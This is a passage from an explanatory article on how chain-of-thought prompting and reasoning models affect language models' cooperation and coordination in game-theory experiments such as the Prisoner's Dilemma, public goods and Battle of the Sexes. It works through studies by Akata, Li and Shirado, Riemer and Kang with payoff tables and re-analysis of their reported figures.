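# Does step-by-step reasoning make language models more or less cooperative?

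## The games and the ways a model is made to reason

Researchers study how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, treat other players by having them play short games for points. In some experiments, they make the model reason before it moves. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 coordinated with its partner more often when it was asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, contributed to a public good in 96% of trials, but in only 33% when it was asked to work through its decision in steps.

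The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because the experiments used different games and different ways of getting the model to reason. Judging how much either difference matters takes a little game theory.

### Four games

The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, with player 1's points first:

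| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player 1 defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 10 by defecting instead of 8 by cooperating, and if player 2 defects, player 1 earns 5 by defecting instead of 0. Defecting is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, an action that earns more whatever the others do. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so if both players follow their dominant strategy, each earns 5 instead of the 8 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

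The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its payoffs, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Here the payoffs are 10 > 8 > 5 > 0. A player needs to know only its own payoffs, not what its partner is like, to conclude that it should defect. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect.

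Many sets of payoffs satisfy that ordering, and papers on language models do not all use the same ones. Li and Shirado start each player with 100 points to keep or give to the partner, who receives double. Mutual cooperation leaves each player with 200 and mutual defection with 100, while a lone defector gets 300 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is therefore worth 100 extra points whatever the partner does. In the version used by Akata and colleagues, it is worth only 2 extra points against a cooperator but 5 against a defector, so a player has more to gain by avoiding exploitation than by exploiting the partner. Cooperation rates from two papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore reflect responses to rather different incentives.

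The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Li and Shirado's version four players have 100 points each, and each either keeps them or puts all of them into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among the four, whoever paid in. A player who contributes 100 points thus gets 50 of them back. What a player earns depends on how many of the other three contribute:

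| Others who contribute | Earnings if the player contributes | Earnings if the player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, a player earns 50 more by keeping the points, so keeping them is the dominant strategy. But each contribution gives the other three players 50 points each, so the group gains 100 overall. Each player ends with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if none do. The player in the bottom right cell, who gets 250 while the others contribute, is free-riding.

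Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the general formula for player *i*:

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

Here *e* is the starting endowment, *c* a contribution, α the factor that multiplies the pool and *N* the number of players. Contributing one more point changes the giver's own earnings by α/N − 1 and the group's total by α − 1. The game is a dilemma when α lies between 1 and N, because giving then lowers the giver's earnings but raises the group's total. With α = 2 and N = 4, the giver loses half a point for each point given. In their own experiment, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set α at 1.6 and had seven agents play, each free to contribute any part of 20 tokens. Generosity is harder in this setting than in Li and Shirado's because, when all seven share one pool, a contributed token returns only about 0.23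 to its giver and adds 0.6 rather than 1 to the group's total.

In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points between itself and a partner, who has no say. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy. The game is not a social dilemma in the sense above, because giving points away doesn't increase the total. Since the partner makes no decisions, a gift can't be a bet on how the partner will behave, so researchers use the game to isolate a player's willingness to give up points for someone else's benefit.

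The Battle of the Sexes is a different sort of game. The traditional story (the name is as old as it sounds) has a couple deciding between football and ballet. One prefers football and the other ballet, but an evening apart is worth nothing to either of them. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

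Neither player has a dominant strategy here. If player 2 goes to the football, player 1 should too, but if player 2 goes to the ballet, player 1 does better to go along and get 7 than to insist on football and get 0. Player 1 therefore needs a best response, which is the action with the highest payoff given what it expects player 2 to do. Let *q* be the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 picking football. Football then earns player 1 an average of 10*q* and ballet 7(1 − *q*), so football is the better choice when *q* exceeds 7/17, or about 41%.

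In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the same calculation always favors defecting. If *q* is now the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 8*q* on average and defecting earns 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperating would earn more only if *q* were above 5/3, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can improve its payoff unilaterally, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Introduction to Game Theory* explains. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, and the only one in the public goods game is for nobody to contribute. The Battle of the Sexes has three: both players choose football, both choose ballet, or both randomise, each picking its own favourite with probability 10/17. When they randomise, they meet in slightly under half of the rounds and average about 4.1 points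 each, which is less than either would earn if they always met at the other's favourite. Equilibrium reasoning alone doesn't tell the players which of the three to aim for. Over many rounds, they can average 8.5 points each by taking turns, and Akata and colleagues note that human players often settle into that pattern.

### Coordination and cooperation

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, while cooperation means accepting a loss, or giving up a gain, so that others or the group do better. A perfectly selfish player that predicts its partner well will coordinate well in the Battle of the Sexes, because matching is in its own interest. The same player will defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however accurate its predictions. An instruction that improves a model's predictions can therefore help it coordinate, but there is no similar reason to expect it to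 make the model more cooperative in a single round.

The line between dilemmas and coordination games is not perfectly clean. In the dilemmas, a player who cooperates gives up points even when they know exactly what everyone else will do. Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes also looks like a concession, because the player accepts 7 points on the rounds when the partner gets 10. But if the partner is going to the ballet, the player gets 7 points by joining and 0 by not joining.

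Repetition also makes it harder to tell whether cooperating is a mistake. Players meet once in a one-shot game but many times in a repeated game, where a move in one round can affect how the partner plays in the next, so even a selfish player may have a reason to cooperate. Akata and colleagues had their models play ten rounds and told them so in advance. When the final round is known, a selfish player should still defect throughout. Nothing follows round ten, so it should defect there. Round nine then cannot influence round ten, so it should defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. This argument fails when the players do not know when the game will end, because it has no known final round to start from. Li and Shirado's main tests lasted a single round, but their prompts stated that "future interaction" was uncertain. If a model cooperates under those instructions, the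 payoff table for one round is not enough to determine whether it has made a mistake.

### Five things called reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In their basic set-up, Akata and colleagues asked for a one-token answer naming the chosen option, which leaves no room for written reasoning. When more text comes between the question and the move, the move depends on that text too.

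Researchers make a model reason by changing the prompt (the text the model receives), the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) or the amount of computation before the answer. They call all of these methods reasoning.

| Intervention | Prompt | Weights | Computation before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | Asks for written steps | Same | More |
| Reflection on a first answer | Shows the first answer and asks for another | Same | More |
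| Predicting the partner first | Asks for a prediction, then a move | Same | Somewhat more |
| Reasoning model in place of a standard one | Same | Different | Usually much more |
| Effort setting within one model | Same | Same | More or less, as set |

Step-by-step prompting is usually called chain-of-thought prompting. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o fill in a form with two fields, a list of reasoning steps and a conclusion. They fixed the number of steps in advance and asked again whenever the model returned a different number. They use this number to measure how much the model deliberates, which doesn't show how well it deliberates. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and then of defecting, compared the outcomes, and finished by accounting for uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The aim of maximising its own points was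 not in the game's instructions and first appeared in the model's reasoning.

To make GPT-4o reflect, Li and Shirado let it answer, left its answer in the conversation, and added: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." A request to respond again may lead a model to change its first answer, whatever that answer was. Since GPT-4o began by contributing in 96% of trials, almost any change would count as a loss of cooperation.

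In the technique Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought (SCoT), the model first predicts what the other player will do and then uses that prediction to choose its own move. A general request for step-by-step reasoning leaves GPT-4o to decide what to think about, whereas SCoT directs it to consider the other player's likely move.

With reasoning models, by contrast, the developer has changed the model itself, training it to produce long reasoning before it answers. This is done mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In the preprint of their paper, Li and Shirado report that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, took an average of 25.89 seconds to respond in their games, compared with 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o. They compare such pairs from several developers, and assume that two models from the same developer share most of their training data and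 architecture because they were released close together (May 2024 for GPT-4o and December 2024 for o1). The assumption is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can check it, and Li and Shirado concede that the models may differ in other ways. A gap between GPT-4o and o1 could therefore come from the deliberation or from anything else OpenAI changed in those seven months.

Some reasoning models have a setting for how much they deliberate, and varying it avoids that problem because the weights stay the same. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. Li and Shirado did something similar with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they group the test with their comparisons between models. They ran Claude without its "extended thinking" mode and then with it, on a budget of 6,144 tokens. Effort comparisons can still change something besides effort.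 *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) ran Google's Gemini in a Prisoner's Dilemma at four levels of effort, but at the lowest level it also rewrote the prompt to ask for only a decision, so any difference between that level and the next could come from less computation or from the different instructions.

### Three views

Researchers have drawn three broad views from these experiments. The first is that reasoning about the partner helps, because a model that predicts the other player's move can adapt its own. The second is that deliberation erodes cooperation, because models tend to share and contribute when they answer immediately, and reasoning leads them to the option with the higher individual payoff. The third is that the effect depends on what the model reasons about. The same amount of deliberation can end in cooperation or defection, depending on whether the model considers only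 the current round's payoffs or also who its partner is and how that partner will respond.

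## The case that predicting the partner helps

A model can miss its best response either by mispredicting its partner or by choosing a move that doesn't fit a correct prediction. The case for predicting the partner is that models often make the second mistake. They correctly say what the partner will do next when asked, but the answer doesn't affect the move they choose. If that is the problem, a simple remedy is to ask for the prediction first and keep it in the text the model reads when it is asked for a move. In a game where both players gain by matching, a better response also benefits the partner.

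### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Most of the evidence comes from Akata and colleagues, who first had five language models play 144 different two-player games for ten rounds each. They scored each model by its earnings as a share of the maximum possible. GPT-4 did best overall. It earned 99% of the maximum in games where both players want the same outcome and 87% in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but only 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

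To find out what was going wrong, they paired GPT-4 with some simple programs. One alternated between football and ballet, a pattern that people often settle into, and started with the option that earns GPT-4 more points. GPT-4 chose that option in every round, so it matched its partner only half the time. Over ten rounds that earns 50 points, while a player who followed the alternation from the start would earn 85. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, which can at least be defended as the correct strategy for a selfish player, but its inflexibility here only lowered its score.

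The result held across several variations of the game. Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and framed the game as a story about a cooking competition. They also shifted the payoffs gradually from favouring football to favouring ballet. GPT-4 never alternated within a game, and as the payoffs shifted, it switched to repeating whichever option now gave it the higher payoff.

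To test whether GPT-4 had noticed the pattern, the researchers asked it during the game to predict the other player's next move. Its predictions followed the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When they then showed it the same game as a match between two strangers and asked what one of them would do next, it got the pattern right from round 3. So GPT-4 had the information it needed by the middle of the game at the latest, but it kept choosing football.

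### Two prompts instead of one

Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) splits each round into two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 receives the rules and a record of both players' moves and points from earlier rounds, and predicts which option the other player will choose. In the second, it chooses its own move given that prediction.

With these prompts GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5. It chose football in 70% of the rounds and matched its partner in 80%, and those three facts together fix the whole sequence of moves (F for football, B for ballet):

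| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | |
| GPT-4, one prompt | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | 50 |
| GPT-4, SCoT | F | F | F | F | F | B | F | B | F | B | 71 |

In round 1 GPT-4 has no record to learn from, and its choice of football happens to match its partner's. In round 2 the record contains only that match, and GPT-4 chooses football again and gets nothing. By round 6 the record shows the partner playing football, ballet, football, ballet, football. The answer to the first prompt should now be ballet, and given that answer, GPT-4 has an easy choice between 7 points for ballet and 0 for football.

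GPT-4's predictions had become reliable in round 5 in the earlier test too, so with SCoT it seems to have used them as soon as they were reliable. The exact round deserves little weight, though, because Akata and colleagues reported in the preprint that the alternation started in round 6.

In this game GPT-4 was player 1, the one who prefers football. The paper's text describes only that success, but its chart of matching rates covers both seats, and the picture from the other seat is different:

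| Partner | GPT-4 as player 1: one prompt | SCoT | GPT-4 as player 2: one prompt | SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always football | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always ballet | 60% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Alternating | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Claude 2 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 60% | 90% | 60% | 100% |

With most partners, SCoT appears to help GPT-4 even more as player 2 than as player 1. It raised the rate at which GPT-4 joined a partner who always chose football from 0% to 100%. But with the alternating partner, the case that motivated the technique, SCoT lowered matching from 50% to 30%. Matching in three of ten rounds earns at most 30 points, while a player 2 who chose ballet every round would earn 50.

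A player can fall below half against an alternating partner only by switching at the wrong moments. A player who expects the partner to repeat its last move, for instance, misses in every round after the first. Something like that may have happened here, but the rates alone can't confirm it. Each rate is a multiple of ten, and the researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the output, so each cell probably reflects a single ten-round game. Neither the 80% nor the 30% is therefore strong evidence, and the improvement across many different partners is better evidence than any one cell.

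It is also not entirely clear what the prompt changes. Akata and colleagues describe SCoT in one place as predicting the other player's move and in another as imagining the possible actions and their outcomes, which would include working through the payoffs. They also didn't test GPT-4 writing something else of similar length before moving, so their tests can't separate the effect of predicting the partner from the effect of writing anything at all.

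### Ten rounds with a person

Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, because people respond to how their partner plays and simple programs don't. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order, for a small bonus that grew with their points. The researchers told participants that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. They randomly assigned participants to play against GPT-4 either with or without SCoT.

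| Outcome | Estimate (β) | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's average score, Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Both choose the same option, Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
| Person's average score, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Both cooperate, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses account for the data. The 80.6 in the top row means the data are about 81 times as likely if SCoT makes a difference as if it makes none. The 0.2 means the data are five times as likely if SCoT makes no difference as if it makes one.

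The coefficients are standardised, so 0.74 measures the difference in scores relative to how much scores vary from person to person, not in points per round. If scores follow a bell curve and the estimate compares the two groups directly, the average person who faced the SCoT version did better than about 77% of those who faced plain GPT-4, which is a large effect for a change of prompt.

Matching and joint cooperation are yes-or-no outcomes, which researchers usually model in terms of odds. If this paper did so, the 0.33 effect on matching multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which would raise a 50% matching rate to 58%. The 0.24 effect on joint cooperation would raise a 50% rate to 56%. These conversions only illustrate the scale, because the paper charts the actual rates without giving figures. The effect on scores is measured on a different scale, so one can't conclude that it was more than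 twice the effect on matching.

Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit these differences to the prompt. How the prompt produced them is less clear, particularly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because joint cooperation takes two. GPT-4 may have cooperated more, or the people may have cooperated more with it. The second possibility is a live one, since participants facing the SCoT version were more likely to think they were playing a human (β = 0.54), and people may treat a supposed human more kindly. (The interval printed beside that estimate, 0.05 to 0.42, doesn't contain it and matches the one for joint cooperation, so it is probably a copying slip. The test statistic implies something like 0.41 to 0.67.)

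SCoT may still affect scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the experiment found no clear difference there, because the interval runs from a modest loss to a fairly large gain. The experiment is evidence that SCoT helped people and GPT-4 coordinate, and that any effect on cooperation was smaller and less certain.

### When the prediction is right and the move is wrong

If stating a prediction is enough to make a model use it, the same trick should work on other models. Researchers at IBM and the Mila institute in Montreal tried it on the open models of 2023 and 2024. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behavior to them. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret, which is the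 gap between what a player earned and what it could have earned against the same partner:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here *r* is the player's reward in round *t*, and *r*\* is the reward from the best possible play. They also calculate a third number, the regret of an imaginary player that responds perfectly to the model's own predictions. Comparing this with the model's actual regret shows how much the model loses by not using its predictions.

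The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, close to the 1 expected from random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Choosing evenly among the three moves is the game's Nash equilibrium and is safe against an unknown opponent, but it is a very poor strategy against one who keeps repeating the same move.

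So far this agrees with what happened to GPT-4. The trouble for SCoT comes when Riemer and colleagues apply it. They gave the newer Llama 3 70B several kinds of prompt, again with partners who never changed their move, and recorded its regret per round:

| What Llama 3 70B received | Rock, paper, scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
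| A request for step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Its own prediction first (SCoT) | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| The partner's actual next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| *For comparison: a simple learning program* | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

SCoT beat general step-by-step reasoning in two of the three games, which gives some support to the idea that thinking about the partner helps in a way that general reasoning does not. In the Battle of the Sexes, however, Llama 3 did slightly worse with SCoT than with a plain question. A variant that took the prediction directly from the model's token probabilities did far worse, with a regret of 3.44. The row below SCoT in the table is stronger evidence against this idea. There the researchers told Llama 3 what the partner was about to do instead of asking it to predict, and it still lost 1.34 per round in a game where the best move is to match the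 partner's.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, SCoT lowered Llama 3's regret by making it less cooperative. Defecting is always the best response to an unchanging partner, so a player that defects more has less regret.

SCoT may have helped these models much less than it helped GPT-4 because the games were ten times as long or because the models were weaker. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to reason over the lengthening record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dropping either the payoffs or the record from the prompt cut Llama 3's regret from about 0.8 to between 0.2 and 0.25. Under either explanation, SCoT would help only models that can already work out a best response once they have the prediction.

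*Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists three possible reasons for the gap between predicting and acting. The model may lack the ability to represent what others will do. It may have the ability but not use it unless the prompt calls for it. Or it may represent the partner's behavior well, but select its move through a process unconnected to that representation.

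They take SCoT's success as support for the second explanation, and suggest that models draw on what they know about other minds only when the text looks like a question about other minds. A payoff table with a request for one letter doesn't look like such a question. Tests with classic false-belief puzzles, in which a character doesn't know that someone has moved an object, give this some support. When researchers change the puzzle so that the character does know, models sometimes answer as if it were the familiar version, apparently because the two look alike.

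Llama 3's failures fit the third explanation better. Once the partner's next move is written in the prompt, the model no longer has to predict it, so the loss must come from the step between knowing the move and responding to it. The two explanations may well hold for different models. To separate them properly, van Duijn and colleagues propose changing a model's internal representation of its partner's beliefs in the middle of a game and watching whether its moves change. They know of nobody who has done this. In similar work with written false-belief stories, altering such representations changed the model's answers, but the model only had to answer questions about beliefs, not act on them.

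Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning its developers trained it on the larger model's output. In rock, paper, scissors against an unchanging partner, its regret was only 0.07, better than the simple learning program, yet it predicted the partner correctly just 64% of the time. If it had responded perfectly to those predictions, its regret would have been 0.54 per round. It also played better than its stated predictions would have allowed in the Battle of the Sexes. This is the reverse of GPT-4's problem. A separate prompt asking for a prediction might not help a model like this, and might even make it play worse.

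The same model did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner who played something close to tit-for-tat (copying the other player's previous move). It predicted 89% of that partner's moves but lost 4.8 per round, compared with 0.25 for the learning program. To play well against tit-for-tat, a player has to consider how the partner will react to its own move, which a prediction of the partner's next move doesn't include.

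### What a correct prediction can guarantee

Suppose that a model did learn to predict its partner and did act on the predictions. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, works out mathematically where that leads in a repeated game with no fixed end. The paper's main procedure, posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR), has the player predict the partner's whole strategy instead of its next move:

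1. The player keeps a list of strategies that the partner might be following, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every round.
2. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It chooses the plan for the rest of the game that earns the most against the strategy it drew.

The value of a plan σ against a strategy *g*, after a history *h* of earlier rounds, is

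$$V(\sigma, g, h) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[u_1 + \lambda u_2 + \lambda^2 u_3 + \dots\right]$$

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the player's payoffs in the rounds still to come, 𝔼 is the average over the ways those rounds might go, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the player values each round compared with the one before it. With λ near 0 only the current round matters.

A perfectly rational player would weigh all the strategies at once instead of drawing one. Kang uses a single draw because language models produce text by sampling and don't reliably pick the option with the highest expected value, so a theory about them should allow for some randomness. The expected loss from this is small when the player is fairly sure of its partner. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, it is at most the probability that two independent draws from the list would disagree. If the player gives one strategy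 90% and another 10%, that bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01, or 0.18, and it shrinks to zero as the player becomes certain.

SCoT is a simpler relative of this procedure. In Kang's formal version, the player predicts the partner's single most likely next move and picks the best reply to it for the current round. It is not strictly a case of PS-BR, because it ignores the player's uncertainty about that prediction. Suppose player 1 in the Battle of the Sexes thinks the partner has a 45% chance of choosing football. The partner's most likely move is then ballet, so SCoT picks ballet, although football has the higher expected payoff (4.5 points against 3.85).

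The guarantees require that players see every move, that the partner's true strategy is on the player's list with a probability above zero, and that the evidence from play eventually rules out every listed strategy that would call for a different response. The theory also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, that have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Finally, the proof assumes that language models update their beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes, and Kang cites theoretical and experimental work to support this.

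Under these assumptions, players who use PS-BR end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. A player who never ruled out the others' real strategies eventually forecasts play accurately. Nearly every strategy it draws then calls for the same response as the real one, so its plan is almost the best available. When this is true of every player, none can gain much by changing plans. The theorem gives no upper limit on how long this takes, and ten rounds may be far too few.

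The result for SCoT is weaker. If every player uses it and learns to predict the others, their moves eventually form a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Battle of the Sexes, this means the players go to the same event, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they both defect. The proof requires that no player chooses randomly, because otherwise a player who predicts only the most likely move can keep being wrong.

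Kang then tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a 2026 open model from Alibaba, and switched off its built-in reasoning for the plain condition. Two copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after each one from then on. They played each of five games 20 times: the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and three economic games. The score was the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which the players' moves fitted an equilibrium.

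SCoT scored 100% in all five games, but the plain prompt also scored 100% in four of them, including the Battle of the Sexes, so the weakness that SCoT had corrected in GPT-4 didn't show up here. This test wasn't a direct replication, because it paired two copies of one model, which may settle on a pattern more easily than GPT-4 did with an alternating partner.

SCoT made a difference only in a market game where a seller chooses between high and low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy, raising the score from 0% to 100%. The single-round equilibrium is low quality and no sale, which leaves both players with nothing, while an honest sale would give each 3 points. Either outcome counts as a success, but Kang interprets most of these successes as the no-sale equilibrium.

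When Kang hid the payoffs and let the players learn them from noisy rewards, SCoT did worse than the plain prompt in a game about price promotions (71% versus 100%) and in one about a helper whose recipient can shirk (60% versus 69%).

In a harder test, the players had to keep up one particular cooperative pattern. The prompt described the pattern and told each player to expect the other to follow it. PS-BR managed this in at least 99.5% of the scored rounds in every game with known payoffs. The model had considerable help, since it only had to name the partner's strategy from a short list, and a simulation then compared the possible plans and picked the best one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner's strategy was to cooperate but punish a defection for three rounds. Defecting against that strategy gains 2 points immediately but forgoes at least 9 over the next three rounds, so a simulation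 that runs far enough ahead will show that defecting loses points overall.

SCoT players got the same description of the same partner. They scored 0% in all five games, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they never both cooperated in the scored rounds, as one would expect of players who look only one round ahead.

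## The case that deliberation erodes cooperation

Kang's SCoT players learned to predict each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defected anyway. According to the second view, more deliberation of almost any kind makes models more likely to defect. Its proponents think a model's conciliatory default, its readiness to share and concede, lasts only until the model works through the payoffs.

Li and Shirado make the case most directly in their preprint, which draws on dual-process theories from psychology. These theories divide human thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2", and some psychologists hold that System 1 inclines people to cooperate while System 2 makes them selfish. Li and Shirado point out that models needn't have followed this pattern, since a model might identify the benefit of free-riding immediately and choose cooperation only after reasoning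 about how the whole group would fare.

### More steps, fewer contributions

With 15 reasoning steps, GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96% to 33%. Each figure comes from 100 trials, which gives a margin of error of about nine points around the 33%, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Five or six reasoning steps were enough to cut cooperation by about 60%, and going on to 15 made little further difference. Cooperation therefore seems to drop early in the reasoning rather than fall with each added step. Once GPT-4o has written down what it would earn by contributing and by keeping its points, the comparison already favors keeping them, and ten further steps don't change that. Even with 15 steps, though, GPT-4o contributed in a third of the trials.

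Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer had a similar effect. Li and Shirado report that reflection lowered the cooperation rate by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, because rates measured over 100 trials can only differ by whole percentage points. A drop from 97% to 41% would produce that figure, so GPT-4o probably still contributed in about four trials out of ten.

Asking GPT-4o to reflect invites it to change an earlier answer. The step-by-step test avoids that flaw but has another, because Li and Shirado required a structured form in that condition and accepted plain text in the others. Since cooperation fell in both tests, neither flaw is likely to explain the whole drop.

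In both cases, the cooperative choice was always "Option A", and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomise the order. A model that tends to pick the first option when it answers immediately would look cooperative simply because of that order. The dictator game provides a partial check because it asks for a number of points instead of a letter.

### Standard models against reasoning models

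The same researchers then compared standard models with reasoning models from the same developer, again with 100 trials of each game. These are the results for OpenAI's pair and for Google's:

| Model | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's Dilemma: trials with cooperation | Public goods game: trials with a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16 | 20 |
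| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3 | 2 |

In the two social dilemmas, the reasoning models did nearly the opposite of their standard counterparts. A preference for Option A can't fully explain this, because the dictator game also shows a decline in cooperation, though a much smaller one.

The average for o1 in the dictator game is also misleading. GPT-4o split the points evenly in 99 of its 100 trials, while o1 gave nothing in 16. The average and spread that Li and Shirado report for o1 are exactly what 16 trials of giving nothing and 84 even splits would produce. So o1 nearly always made one of those two choices, usually the even split, rather than giving slightly less every time.

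That fits poorly with the idea that calculation leads to the individually profitable choice. Of the three games, the dictator game requires the least calculation, and a model that maximised its own points would keep all 100 every time. One possible reason for the difference is that the partner in the dictator game starts with nothing, while everyone in the two dilemmas starts with 100 points. Keeping points in a dilemma may therefore look less unfair, because it leaves the others with what they already had.

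Li and Shirado also ran pairs from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Alibaba. In all five pairs, the reasoning version gave or cooperated less in all three games, though the size of the drop varied greatly. Fifteen results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance, even though results from the same pair are not independent. But not every standard model cooperated by default in every game. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of its 100 trials of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its reasoning counterpart could cooperate only slightly less.

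### Mixed groups over ten rounds

A model that free-rides may just be playing well, as one would expect from a system that outperforms its predecessors on other problems. To test whether such a model does well over time, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in all five possible mixes, and ran a ten-round public goods game 100 times with each mix.

Every player received 100 points each round. This amount was kept fixed because o1 had contributed somewhat more in earlier tests when it started with more points. The players did not know how many rounds there would be. After each round, they learned how many of the others had contributed, and they read in the prompt that they would play again with the same group.

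Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o kept contributing at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups stayed at around 20%. Li and Shirado report an average total payoff after ten rounds of 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups.

These totals fit the group's net gain, meaning what its members earned on top of the points they were given. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group, so four players over ten rounds can gain at most 4,000. On that reading, GPT-4o contributed in 98% of its decisions and o1 in 18.5%, which agrees with the cooperation rates in the paper. The totals can't be one player's earnings, which are at most 250 points a round, or 2,500 over ten rounds, or the whole group's earnings, which would be 4,000 even if no one contributed. With the points they were given included, the average GPT-4o player finished with 1,983 points and the average o1 player with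 1,185.

The more o1 players a mixed group had, the less it earned. One can see why from the opening round. In the preprint, Li and Shirado put the starting rate of cooperation at 95% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1, which implies these average earnings in round one:

| o1 players in the group | Overall cooperation rate | Each GPT-4o earns | Each o1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 195 | – |
| 1 | 76% | 157.5 | 232.5 |
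| 2 | 57.5% | 120 | 195 |
| 3 | 39% | 82.5 | 157.5 |
| 4 | 20% | – | 120 |

Replacing one GPT-4o player with o1 raises that seat's earnings by 37.5 points and lowers each of the other three players' earnings by the same amount, so the group loses 75 points overall. Anyone choosing a model to play on their behalf would therefore face a public goods dilemma. In the opening round, o1 earns more whichever models the other three players are, but if four people all choose o1, each gets 120 points instead of the 195 they would get with GPT-4o.

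o1's earnings advantage didn't last, because GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, while o1 became slightly more cooperative. GPT-4o's contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. A player who keeps its points always finishes a round 100 points ahead of a contributor in the same group, so the gap in earnings between the two models shrinks along with the gap in cooperation. This is presumably why the published paper claims only that o1 earned more "at least in early rounds", a qualification the preprint didn't include.

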